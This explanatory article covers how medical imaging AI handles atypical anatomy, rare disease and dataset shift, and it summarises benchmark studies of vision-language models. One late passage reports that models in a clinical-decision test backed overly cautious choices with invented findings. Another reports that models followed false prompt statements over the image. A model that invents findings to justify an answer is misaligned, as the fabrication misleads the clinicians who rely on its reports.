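# Medical imaging AI and atypical scans: errors, evidence and oversight

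## Atypical scans and the systems that read them

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses radiology scans (X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound) and digital images of tissue on pathology slides. Most of it now uses machine learning. Developers collect thousands of images for which doctors have recorded the findings, and a training procedure adjusts a model's internal settings until its outputs match those findings. The model works best on the kinds of bodies and diseases that were common in its training data. An atypical case is a scan or slide whose anatomy or disease looks different from most examples of its kind. Such cases make up a small share of the training data, and usually of the test data too, so a model can score well overall and still get them wrong.

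A woman with a long-standing cough might have a chest X-ray that shows situs inversus, a complete mirror-image arrangement of the organs, with her heart pointing to the right and her liver on the left. A radiologist would check the side marker, the small L or R on the film, in case someone had flipped the image, and would then recognise the condition. It is relevant to her cough because some people with situs inversus also have primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disorder in which the airways fail to clear mucus. Software that detects only lung nodules would report nothing about the heart. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, would respond to a direct question about which way the heart points, but might be wrong. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) put that question to a range of VLMs in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, and most of the models placed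 the tip of the heart on the left.

### Five kinds of atypical case

An anatomical variant is a body structure that differs from the usual form. Examples are situs inversus, a sixth finger, and horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at their lower ends. Many people with a variant are healthy. Harm comes later, when a surgeon plans an operation around anatomy the patient does not have, or when nobody looks for a disorder that tends to accompany the variant.

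Rare diseases are difficult for imaging AI because few scans show them. Lymphangioleiomyomatosis, which mostly affects women and causes thin-walled cysts throughout the lungs, may appear only a few times in a large collection of chest scans, or not at all. A detector cannot name the disease if its list of findings omits it, however clear the image.

A common disease with an unusual appearance is easier to overlook when judging a product. Lung cancer usually shows up as a nodule or a mass, but one form spreads along the walls of the air sacs and resembles pneumonia. A developer can train a system on plenty of lung cancers and truthfully report good results for the disease, even though the system misses the pneumonia-like form.

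Harmless features that mimic disease can also cause false alarms. When a bedridden patient lies on the X-ray plate, a fold of skin can produce a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. A nipple can look like a nodule. The patient then risks a needless further scan or, at worst, a needless chest drain.

The remaining kind consists of changes left by surgery or implants. After surgeons remove a whole lung, fluid gradually fills the space, and that half of the chest turns white on an X-ray. A large and dangerous collection of fluid around a lung that is still there looks much the same. The patient's history immediately distinguishes the two, but many models receive only the image.

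These categories overlap, since a horseshoe kidney can also contain a tumour. They also depend on the training data. A newborn's chest is routine in a children's hospital but atypical for a model trained only on adults.

How often do such cases come up? Mayer and colleagues put horseshoe kidney at roughly 1 in 500 people, extra fingers or toes at 1 in 800 to 2,700 births, and situs inversus at about 1 in 10,000. Each figure is low, but a hospital does not meet variants one at a time. If variants occur independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that a person has at least one of them is

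1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which for small probabilities is close to their plain sum. The three variants above already give a combined figure between 1 in 300 and 1 in 400. A hundred variants at 1 in 1,000 each would affect about 9.5% of people. That last number is only an illustration, since the true total depends on where one draws the line between a variant and ordinary human difference, but it shows why Mayer and colleagues can call variants individually rare and still describe them as affecting a substantial portion of patients. For the other four kinds a single population figure would mean little. A chest surgery unit sees missing lungs every week, and a cancer centre sees the rare tumours that other hospitals send to it.

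### What goes in and what comes out

The way a system fails on an atypical case depends a good deal on the form of its output. A task-specific model is trained to detect or measure a fixed list of findings. It produces a score for each finding, often with a box or outline on the image, and the software shows the mark if the score exceeds a threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such software CADe if it detects findings and CADx if it helps to diagnose them, for instance by estimating whether a breast lump is malignant. When a scan contains something outside the list, the software usually shows no mark, which a hurried reader can easily take for a normal result.

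Triage software, which the FDA calls CADt, analyses a scan soon after the scanner produces it and can send an alert or move the scan up the radiologist's queue. Since a radiologist still reads every scan, a missed case should delay the diagnosis rather than prevent it, though the delay may be critical for a bleeding patient. Some of these products now check for many conditions at once. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, the company Aidoc announced in January 2026 that the FDA had cleared a triage product that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 findings.

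In pathology, the input is a magnified image of an entire slide. It can contain billions of pixels, too many for most models to process at once. A slide classifier therefore cuts the image into thousands of small tiles, computes a numerical summary of each, and combines the summaries into a score for the whole slide. Paige Prostate Detect, which the FDA authorised in 2021, analyses prostate needle biopsies and points the pathologist to areas that look suspicious for cancer.

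Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and a written question and generate text, with no fixed list of categories to choose from. A VLM could therefore in principle name a horseshoe kidney even if no developer had ever entered it as a category. Because its output is not restricted to a list, it can also describe two ordinary kidneys in fluent medical English when the scan does not show them.

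Report drafters extend this to a full radiology report. Harrison.ai is developing one that uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's clinical history and previous reports to produce a draft for the radiologist to edit and approve. Access to the history should help particularly with surgical changes. But a radiology report covers normal organs as well as diseased ones. A nodule detector does not assess the kidneys, whereas a drafted report on an abdominal scan will normally include a sentence about them, and any such sentence could wrongly describe an atypical patient as typical.

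A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The term, which recurs in company announcements, describes how developers built a system, not what it produces. Aidoc's triage product and the report drafters are both built on foundation models.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three numbers describe how well a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. IntuitionLabs reports that mean sensitivity was 97% and mean specificity 98% across the 11 newly cleared findings in the study Aidoc submitted for its abdominal CT product. Suppose that software with those values processes 10,000 scans, and that 1% of the patients have the disease.

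| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 97 | 198 | 295 |
| Software passes the scan | 3 | 9,702 | 9,705 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 97 out of 100 and specificity is 9,702 out of 9,900. Although both are high, PPV is only 97 out of 295, or 33%, so about two in three alerts are false. If 10% of the patients had the disease, the same software would have a PPV of 84%. By Bayes' rule, PPV depends on how common the condition is, so a PPV measured at one hospital does not apply to another with a different mix of patients.

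All three figures are averages, so they can almost completely hide poor results in a small atypical group. If 5 of the 100 diseased patients have an unusual form of the disease, and the software catches all 95 ordinary cases but only 2 of the 5 unusual ones, overall sensitivity is still 97%, even though sensitivity for the unusual form is 40%. The same can happen with specificity. If 200 of the 9,900 healthy patients have a harmless condition that looks like the disease, and the software wrongly flags 150 of them, specificity within that group is 25%, but the total can still be 198 false alarms and the published specificity 98%.

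The obvious remedy is to report results separately for atypical patients, but these patients are often too rare to give precise estimates. In a test set with 5 atypical cases, each missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points. To collect chest X-rays from 100 people with situs inversus through ordinary practice, a developer would need about a million patients.

### What is in use

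The best public record of these products is the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices. The agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), a log of changes to its device pages. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,230 (76.2%) are in radiology. Cardiovascular devices come second with 154, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA authorised 42 devices in all the years up to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. About 96% of the total came through 510(k) clearance, the route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

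The total of 1,614 includes products other than programs that read scans. The list covers hardware as well as software and is not exhaustive, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks it. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 clearances from 2025 that includes 19 ultrasound systems and 16 MRI systems, compared with 14 triage products. New versions of old products also get their own entries, so the list has more entries than distinct devices. Researchers who examined 1,016 authorisations from the years up to 2024 found that they covered 736 distinct devices.

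Only 9 of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 (0.6%) were for pathology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, which reports on a study led by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani. Yet the first device on the list, from 1995, was a pathology system called PAPNET, used to recheck cervical smears.

Authorisation is also weak evidence that patients fare better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. There is likely to be even less evidence for patients with atypical scans.

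Foundation models have begun to enter this market inside conventional products. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products of this type. The underlying model was trained broadly on chest X-rays, but the American version is a CADe product that marks only four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest and lung roots, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. It would mark the mirrored heart of the woman with situs inversus only if it treated the heart as an abnormality of the central chest. European customers already use a version built on the same model for more than 2.8 million examinations a year. If their patients resemble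 the general population, roughly 280 of those examinations come from people with situs inversus.

Report drafters have not reached that stage in the United States. Several hold a Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a product priority in FDA review but does not permit its sale. In June, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that Aidoc had received one for First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays. Cognita's chest X-ray drafter also had the designation by then. Harrison.ai announced its own in late November in a press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). According to the release, the product is investigational and neither cleared nor approved, and 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever won marketing authorisation.

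Harrison.ai's early results explain the commercial interest. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time. In the company's internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Those tests covered 14 types of finding that call for action, so the figure, like any average, may not hold for unusual patients.

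Mesko concludes that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind report drafters. IntuitionLabs names one exception, UpDoc, an insulin-management program the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc reads no scans and does not appear on the AI list. The rules for generative AI devices are still undecided. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

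## Why a learned expectation can outweigh the image

Most of the models that Mayer and colleagues tested placed a mirrored heart on the left, where the heart is in 9,999 of 10,000 people. Models learn such regularities in training. A model's learned prior is the probability it assigns to each possible answer before taking a particular image into account. Radiologists also have such expectations and would read scans less accurately without them. Probability theory specifies exactly how far a scan should shift an expectation.

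### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds express a probability as a ratio, so a condition that affects 1 person in 500 has odds of 1 to 499. Bayes' rule multiplies these prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the image favours the condition:

odds given the image = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of such an image in a patient with the condition, divided by its probability in a patient without it. With D for the condition and x for the image, the rule reads

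P(D | x) / P(not D | x) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(x | D) / P(x | not D)].

If a chest X-ray's appearance is 100 times as likely in situs inversus as in ordinary anatomy, it raises the odds of situs inversus from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999, a probability of about 1%. Equally strong evidence for horseshoe kidney raises the odds from 1:499 to 100:499, or about 17%. Ordinary anatomy is still more likely in both patients. To reverse that, the image would have to be more than 9,999 times as likely in situs inversus as in ordinary anatomy, or more than 499 times as likely in horseshoe kidney.

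| Image evidence for the variant | Probability of situs inversus (1 in 10,000) | Probability of horseshoe kidney (1 in 500) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 17% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A good CT scan clearly shows the tissue that joins a horseshoe kidney across the midline. Separate kidneys almost never produce that picture, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. A chest X-ray is harder to interpret because someone may have flipped it. If staff flipped one ordinary X-ray in 1,000, mirrored organs could favour situs inversus by at most about 1,000 to 1, which gives a probability of 9%. A legible side marker rules out a flip, making the evidence strong enough to establish the diagnosis.

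A clear image should therefore overcome any prior of this size. If a model still reports ordinary anatomy, it may have extracted too little evidence from the image. The scan might support a horseshoe kidney by a million to one, but the model might compress it into numbers that barely differ from those for two separate kidneys. "Two separate kidneys" is then a reasonable answer given the information the model kept.

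Alternatively, the model may give the prior too much weight. If the prior odds of a horseshoe kidney are 1 to 499, evidence of 10,000 to 1 in its favor should raise its probability to 95%, but counting the prior twice leaves it at 4%. Double counting is an easy mistake because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains, the outputs of classifiers trained in the usual way approximate P(D | x), which already includes the frequency of the disease in the training data. In a VLM, expectations learned from text may add to those learned from images. Mayer and colleagues found hints of both faults in VLMs, but their experiments do not establish where the errors arise.

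### How training produces these errors

Training itself gives a model little reason to handle rare cases well. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline set out the standard procedure in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021). It searches for the model f with the lowest average error over n training examples,

(1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the prediction for image xᵢ lies from the recorded answer yᵢ. Among 100,000 chest X-rays, about 10 would come from people with situs inversus. A model that always places the heart on the left is 99.99% accurate on that collection. If errors all count the same, a change that corrected all 10 mirrored cases but caused 11 new errors elsewhere would make the average worse. A large enough model could learn the variant without losing anything on ordinary patients, but the average would hardly reward it for doing so.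 Developers can give rare images more weight. Dockès and colleagues warn that weighting can make the result less stable and cannot supply a group that the training data lack altogether.

A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot identify an unlisted disease at all. Many classifiers force the probabilities of the listed diseases to add up to 100%. If the list contains only emphysema, fibrosis and "no disease", the classifier must divide 100% among those three even when the scan shows lymphangioleiomyomatosis, and the cysts may well produce a confident answer of emphysema. Software that scores each finding separately would usually mark nothing, as a fracture detector might on a bone altered by Paget's disease. In Bayes' rule, an unlisted disease has prior odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. Extending the list helps only with conditions that somebody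 thought to add. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a new treatment or a previously unseen disease can make any list obsolete.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection to the task. The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. A model may recognize the condition by the chest drain doctors use to treat it, because the tube is much easier to detect on an X-ray than the faint edge of the lung.

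Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In its test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. It did worst on the untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that later work on several models trained on paired images and text reached similar findings.

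Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, connect this behaviour to priors. They built a training set in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other cases did not. If cases with and without pneumothorax are equally common, the odds of pneumothorax are 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without one, before considering the lung itself. The model in effect learned one prior for scans with drains and another for scans without. On scans that broke the pattern, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Kina and Petersen then adjusted the outputs as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, which raised the AUC on those scans to 0.73 without retraining the model.

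Much of the evidence was therefore available inside the model, but the learned prior overrode it. The test set held only 100 scans. The remedy also requires knowing whether each patient has a drain, so nobody can apply it to an anatomical variant that has gone unnoticed.

Models can also use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to chest X-rays that had no findings. This changed the scores for other diseases in every model they tested. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, altered the score for a hernia. Some of these changes were legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart as a side effect. Retraining a model on a mixture of real and edited images largely removed the problem, but the retrained model tended to underrate one disease when another was present.

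A VLM may learn a shortcut from the wording of the question. If a certain wording almost always goes with the answer "yes" in the training data, the image adds little help in predicting the answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions. One model averaged 58.8% correct with the images and 54.8% without them.

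### Hidden stratification

An overall figure can hide poor performance on a subgroup, even one that nobody knows exists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for such unrecognised subgroups within a label. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Suppose a test set contains 950 typical cancers, which the software detects with 95% sensitivity, and 50 atypical ones, which it detects with 40% sensitivity. It finds about 902 of the typical cancers and 20 of the atypical ones, so overall sensitivity is 92%. That figure would only fall to 90% if the software missed every atypical cancer, and only rise to 95% if it caught them all.

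The same effect appears on a smaller scale in real data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a hip fracture model tested on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures, where a doctor would most want help. Poor labels can also make a model less accurate on a subgroup. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", just 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". AUC for that group was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Radiologists often leave minor wear out of their reports, so a model trained on those reports learns to ignore it.

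A radiologist can find such groups by labelling subgroups in the test data beforehand, or by looking through a model's errors for a pattern, which is how the chest drain problem was found. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering the images automatically. On the chest X-rays, this produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84% did. On the bone X-rays, it separated the groups poorly.

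The problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail often do not match the patient details available to developers. A hospital can easily compare results for men and women, but few databases record whether a tumour looked unusual. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering may miss these groups too, because training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task, and its internal representation may no longer contain the differences that set a failing group apart.

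### When the patients change

A model learns its prior from a particular group of patients, and a hospital's patients may differ from that group. Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists three main kinds, described here with x for the image and y for the diagnosis.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
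|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of images, P(x) | What a given image implies, P(y given x) | A model trained mostly on adults receives more scans of children |
| Prevalence shift | How common the disease is, P(y) | What the disease looks like, P(x given y) | A cancer centre adopts a model developed for screening |
| Concept shift | The relation between image and diagnosis | Possibly the images themselves | New guidelines raise the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious |

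In theory, covariate shift does no harm if the model has learned the correct relation between image and label for every kind of image. Dockès and colleagues show that a flexible model can handle the shift, while one that fits only the common cases performs worse. But training data contain so few atypical scans that even a flexible model may not learn the correct relation for them.

Concept shift means that what a model learned from past data is no longer true. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from outside imaging, in which models of hospital patient numbers had problems during the COVID-19 pandemic because admissions shifted sharply towards high-risk patients.

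Only prevalence shift has a simple correction. If a disease had prevalence π in the training data and has prevalence π′ in the hospital, a predicted probability p becomes

p′ = (π′/π)p ÷ [(π′/π)p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − p)].

This is Bayes' rule with the new prior odds in place of the old. Developers often train on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, so π is 50%. If such a model gives a scan a 90% probability of disease and only 1% of the hospital's patients have the disease, the corrected probability is 8.3%. The correction can also raise the probability of a rare diagnosis. About half of people with primary ciliary dyskinesia have situs inversus, so in a clinic for that disorder, the chest X-ray with evidence of 100 to 1 would give a probability of 99% instead of 1%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the correction for several possible diagnoses,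 which multiplies each probability by its own ratio of new to old prevalence and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The formula assumes that the original probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the scans with a score of 90% show the disease. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, caution that modern neural networks are not calibrated by default. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found across 30 medical imaging tasks that calibration generally worsened as prevalence moved away from that of the development data. Recalibrating for the expected prevalence reduced the error rate by an average of 25% compared with using the original scores. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned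 recalibration.

Correcting for prevalence does not help when the disease looks different. If a hospital sees more of the pneumonia-like form of lung cancer, P(x given y) has changed and the formula no longer holds. The formula adjusts for how common cancer is, but the model's error is that it gives too little weight to that appearance as a sign of cancer.

### When the likelier diagnosis is the wrong choice

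Priors prevent a great many errors, which is a reason not to train models to ignore them. Suppose that 10,000 people have rather blurred kidney scans, and that 20 of them have a horseshoe kidney. A reader who goes by the image alone is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has the variant. This reader identifies 18 of the 20 horseshoe kidneys but also reports one in 998 of the 9,980 people who have two separate kidneys, making 1,000 errors in total. A reader who reports two separate kidneys every time makes only 20. By Bayes' rule, an image that favors a horseshoe kidney by 9 to 1 raises its probability from 0.2% to just 1.8%, so two separate kidneys are still far more likely.

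The drain experiment shows the same benefit. When Kina and Petersen removed the influence of the drain, AUC rose on scans that broke the pattern but fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on scans that followed it. Similarly, when Dockès and colleagues used health data to predict whether people smoked, removing the effect of age made the predictions worse in every configuration they tried.

But the reader who makes only 20 errors makes all of them on people with the variant. Counting errors treats a missed variant and a false alarm as equally bad. Often they are not: a surgeon who operates on an unsuspected horseshoe kidney may injure the patient, whereas a false alarm costs a second look at the scan. Let p be the probability of the variant. Reporting ordinary anatomy has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging the scan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is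 the better choice whenever

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this threshold. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 100, the threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1%. The patient whose scan left a 17% probability of horseshoe kidney is well above it. Ordinary kidneys are five times as likely, yet reporting them has an expected harm of 16.7 units, compared with 0.8 for flagging the scan. Going by the image also does less harm across the 10,000 blurred scans. It produces 998 false alarms and two misses, for a total of 1,198 units, while always reporting two separate kidneys produces 2,000 units despite making far fewer errors.

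The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and people will disagree about the true one. With a ratio of 10, the threshold would be 9%, and following the prior on the blurred scans would be correct. Choosing the most likely diagnosis also assumes a ratio, of 1, which few doctors would defend for a dangerous condition. Godau and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the publications they reviewed stated no decision rule, and they presume that most of these used the class with the highest score.

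A hospital can apply a threshold only if the software supplies a usable probability. A detector produces a score that its developer can calibrate, but a drafted report that describes two normal kidneys doesn't show the radiologist whether the alternative had a probability of 17% or practically none.

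## Experiments on whether vision-language models follow the image

A vision-language model that reports two normal kidneys may have relied on the scan, or on the fact that nearly everyone has two. For most patients the answer is the same either way, so accuracy on ordinary scans does not show which one the model used. To find out, researchers have to create a conflict between the image and the expected answer. They can use a scan of a patient with unusual anatomy, rotate or flip an ordinary scan, remove the image, or replace it with another patient's.

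Nearly all the models in these experiments were released between 2024 and mid-2026. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the main benchmark of atypical anatomy. The scores are evidence of how such models fail, but current models may do better.

### AdversarialAnatomyBench

Mayer and colleagues assembled the AdversarialAnatomyBench benchmark from public image collections. It contains 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy, covering 20 regions of the body and seven kinds of imaging, including CT, ultrasound and ordinary photographs. Its 34 questions ask for a number or a category, such as how many fingers a hand has, and need little medical knowledge. Mayer and colleagues erased any marks that would give the answer away. For CT and MRI, they chose a single slice from which a person could answer the question.

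One experiment tested 25 vision-language models, 23 from 2025 and two from early 2026. On average, the models were correct on 71% of the typical images and 28% of the atypical ones. Three medical students with little experience of radiology scored 91% on the typical images and 83% on the atypical ones, so the images contain the information needed to answer.

Mayer and colleagues also measured the bias rate, the share of atypical images for which a model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. This rate helps distinguish a model that assumes typical anatomy from one that is inaccurate for other reasons.

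| | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |
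| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 18% | 76% |

The first three models in the table did best on atypical anatomy. The paper's abstract reports their drops in relative terms, as 39% to 51%. The absolute drops are 26 to 41 percentage points. For example, GPT-5 fell from 80% to 44%, a drop of 36 points, or 45% of its original score.

A program that ignored every image and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100% on the typical images and 0% on the atypical ones. A high score on typical images is therefore weak evidence that a model has counted anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest typical score of all 25 models, nearly matching the students, yet its atypical score is below average. Medical training may not help. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, scores 26 points higher than the general model on typical images and 4 points lower on atypical ones.

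Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors on atypical images matched typical anatomy. When a scan showed one fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. They counted five fingers in 74% of the cases with more than five, and two ureters, the tubes that drain the kidneys, in 84% of the cases with a duplicated one. Unlike the finger figure, the kidney figure is open to some dispute, since a doctor might reasonably describe a horseshoe kidney as two kidneys joined together.

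Image quality does not explain the gap. The two groups of images were of similar quality, and the difference persisted when Mayer and colleagues lowered the resolution and contrast of all 200 images and added noise. Some of the images may have been in the models' training data, but that would tend to raise the scores. However, the benchmark is small. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's atypical score runs from 38% to 50%, and the question about the tip of the heart has only four atypical images. GPT-5's 44% average also combines variants it recognised fairly well with 16, out of 34, that it never recognised.

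### Larger models, hints and longer reasoning

Larger models did barely better on the atypical images. Mayer and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from 2025 with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical anatomy but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical anatomy.

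A prompt warning that the image might contain non-standard anatomy helped a little. Seven of eight models gained 4 to 14 points on atypical images, while the eighth, GLM-4.5V, lost 6. A prompt to ignore population biases did not help. Mayer and colleagues tried nine further prompts on three of the models, but none closed the gap. These included instructions to describe the image before answering, to reconsider the first answer, and to reason in German in case English-language training was causing the bias.

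Worked examples did not help either. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each received one typical and one atypical image with the correct answers, then a new image and the same question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help with general images. Two examples may be too few for medical scans, or the differences in scans may be harder to learn from examples than those in everyday pictures.

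Extra reasoning time changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on atypical images by only 1 to 4 points, although it has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Mayer and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover information the model never extracted from the image.

When the prompt allowed "Unsure" as an answer, frontier models chose it for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never chose it. A hospital could hardly use this option to pass difficult cases to a radiologist, because the models chose it no more often for atypical images, which they were likely to get wrong, than for typical ones.

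Mayer and colleagues also asked ten models whether they could see anything atypical in each image. Most answered yes for the majority of both typical and atypical images, although the same models had reported ordinary anatomy when asked for a count. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its explanation identified the relevant variant in only 34% of those. Some of the "typical" images may contain unrelated abnormalities, so a yes for those images was not necessarily wrong.

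### Changing what the model expects

If the wording of a question can have this effect, a prompt should be able to reverse the usual error. Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave them the corresponding answer, and told them to answer differently only if the image contained direct evidence against it. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images and wrong for typical ones.

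| | Atypical images, before and after | Typical images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% → 95% | 80% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% → 82% | 81% → 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% → 50% | 67% → 57% |

The gains on atypical images show little, since the prompt contained the answer. The losses on typical images are more informative because GPT-5 could usually get the right answer from these pictures. It had answered 80% of them correctly, but a false statement in the prompt roughly halved its score. Most of the images were clear to the students, so ambiguity is a weak justification for the prompt's influence.

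In a hospital, the false statement could come from a referral note. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, varied the match between image and text, the clinical history and the wording of the prompt. They found that the models' decisions depended mainly on the text, even when visual evidence was available, and that irrelevant history could also affect those decisions. This complicates the case for giving the patient's history to models that draft reports, since an outdated or mistaken note might lead a model to describe something the scan does not show.

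Mayer and colleagues then tested whether the errors carry over into clinical decisions. They wrote questions with two possible answers for 70 of the images, half of them atypical, so that the right choice depended on the anatomy. One question showed an ultrasound scan of a multiple pregnancy and asked whether one neonatal resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery. The results reversed:

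| | Correct on atypical images | Correct on typical images | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 23% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 43% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 20% | 49% |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. In several cases they supported that choice with invented findings. They had not become better at recognising variants. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 50% overall without seeing any image.

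GPT-5 chose caution for 89% of the atypical patients and 77% of the typical ones, so a cautious choice multiplies the odds that a patient has a variant by only about 1.15. For a condition that affects 1 person in 500, that barely changes the probability, and more than three quarters of typical patients would receive extra attention they did not need. Mayer and colleagues call this test exploratory, and its results could depend heavily on how they phrased the options. The test does show that a test set made up only of atypical patients can make an indiscriminately cautious model look good.

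### Rotated and flipped scans

Anatomical variants are rare, but rotating or flipping an ordinary scan also creates a mismatch with standard anatomy. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated or flipped 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. They asked models whether one organ lay above, below, to the left of or to the right of another, and instructed them to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. The correct answer was yes for half the questions, so guessing would score 50%.

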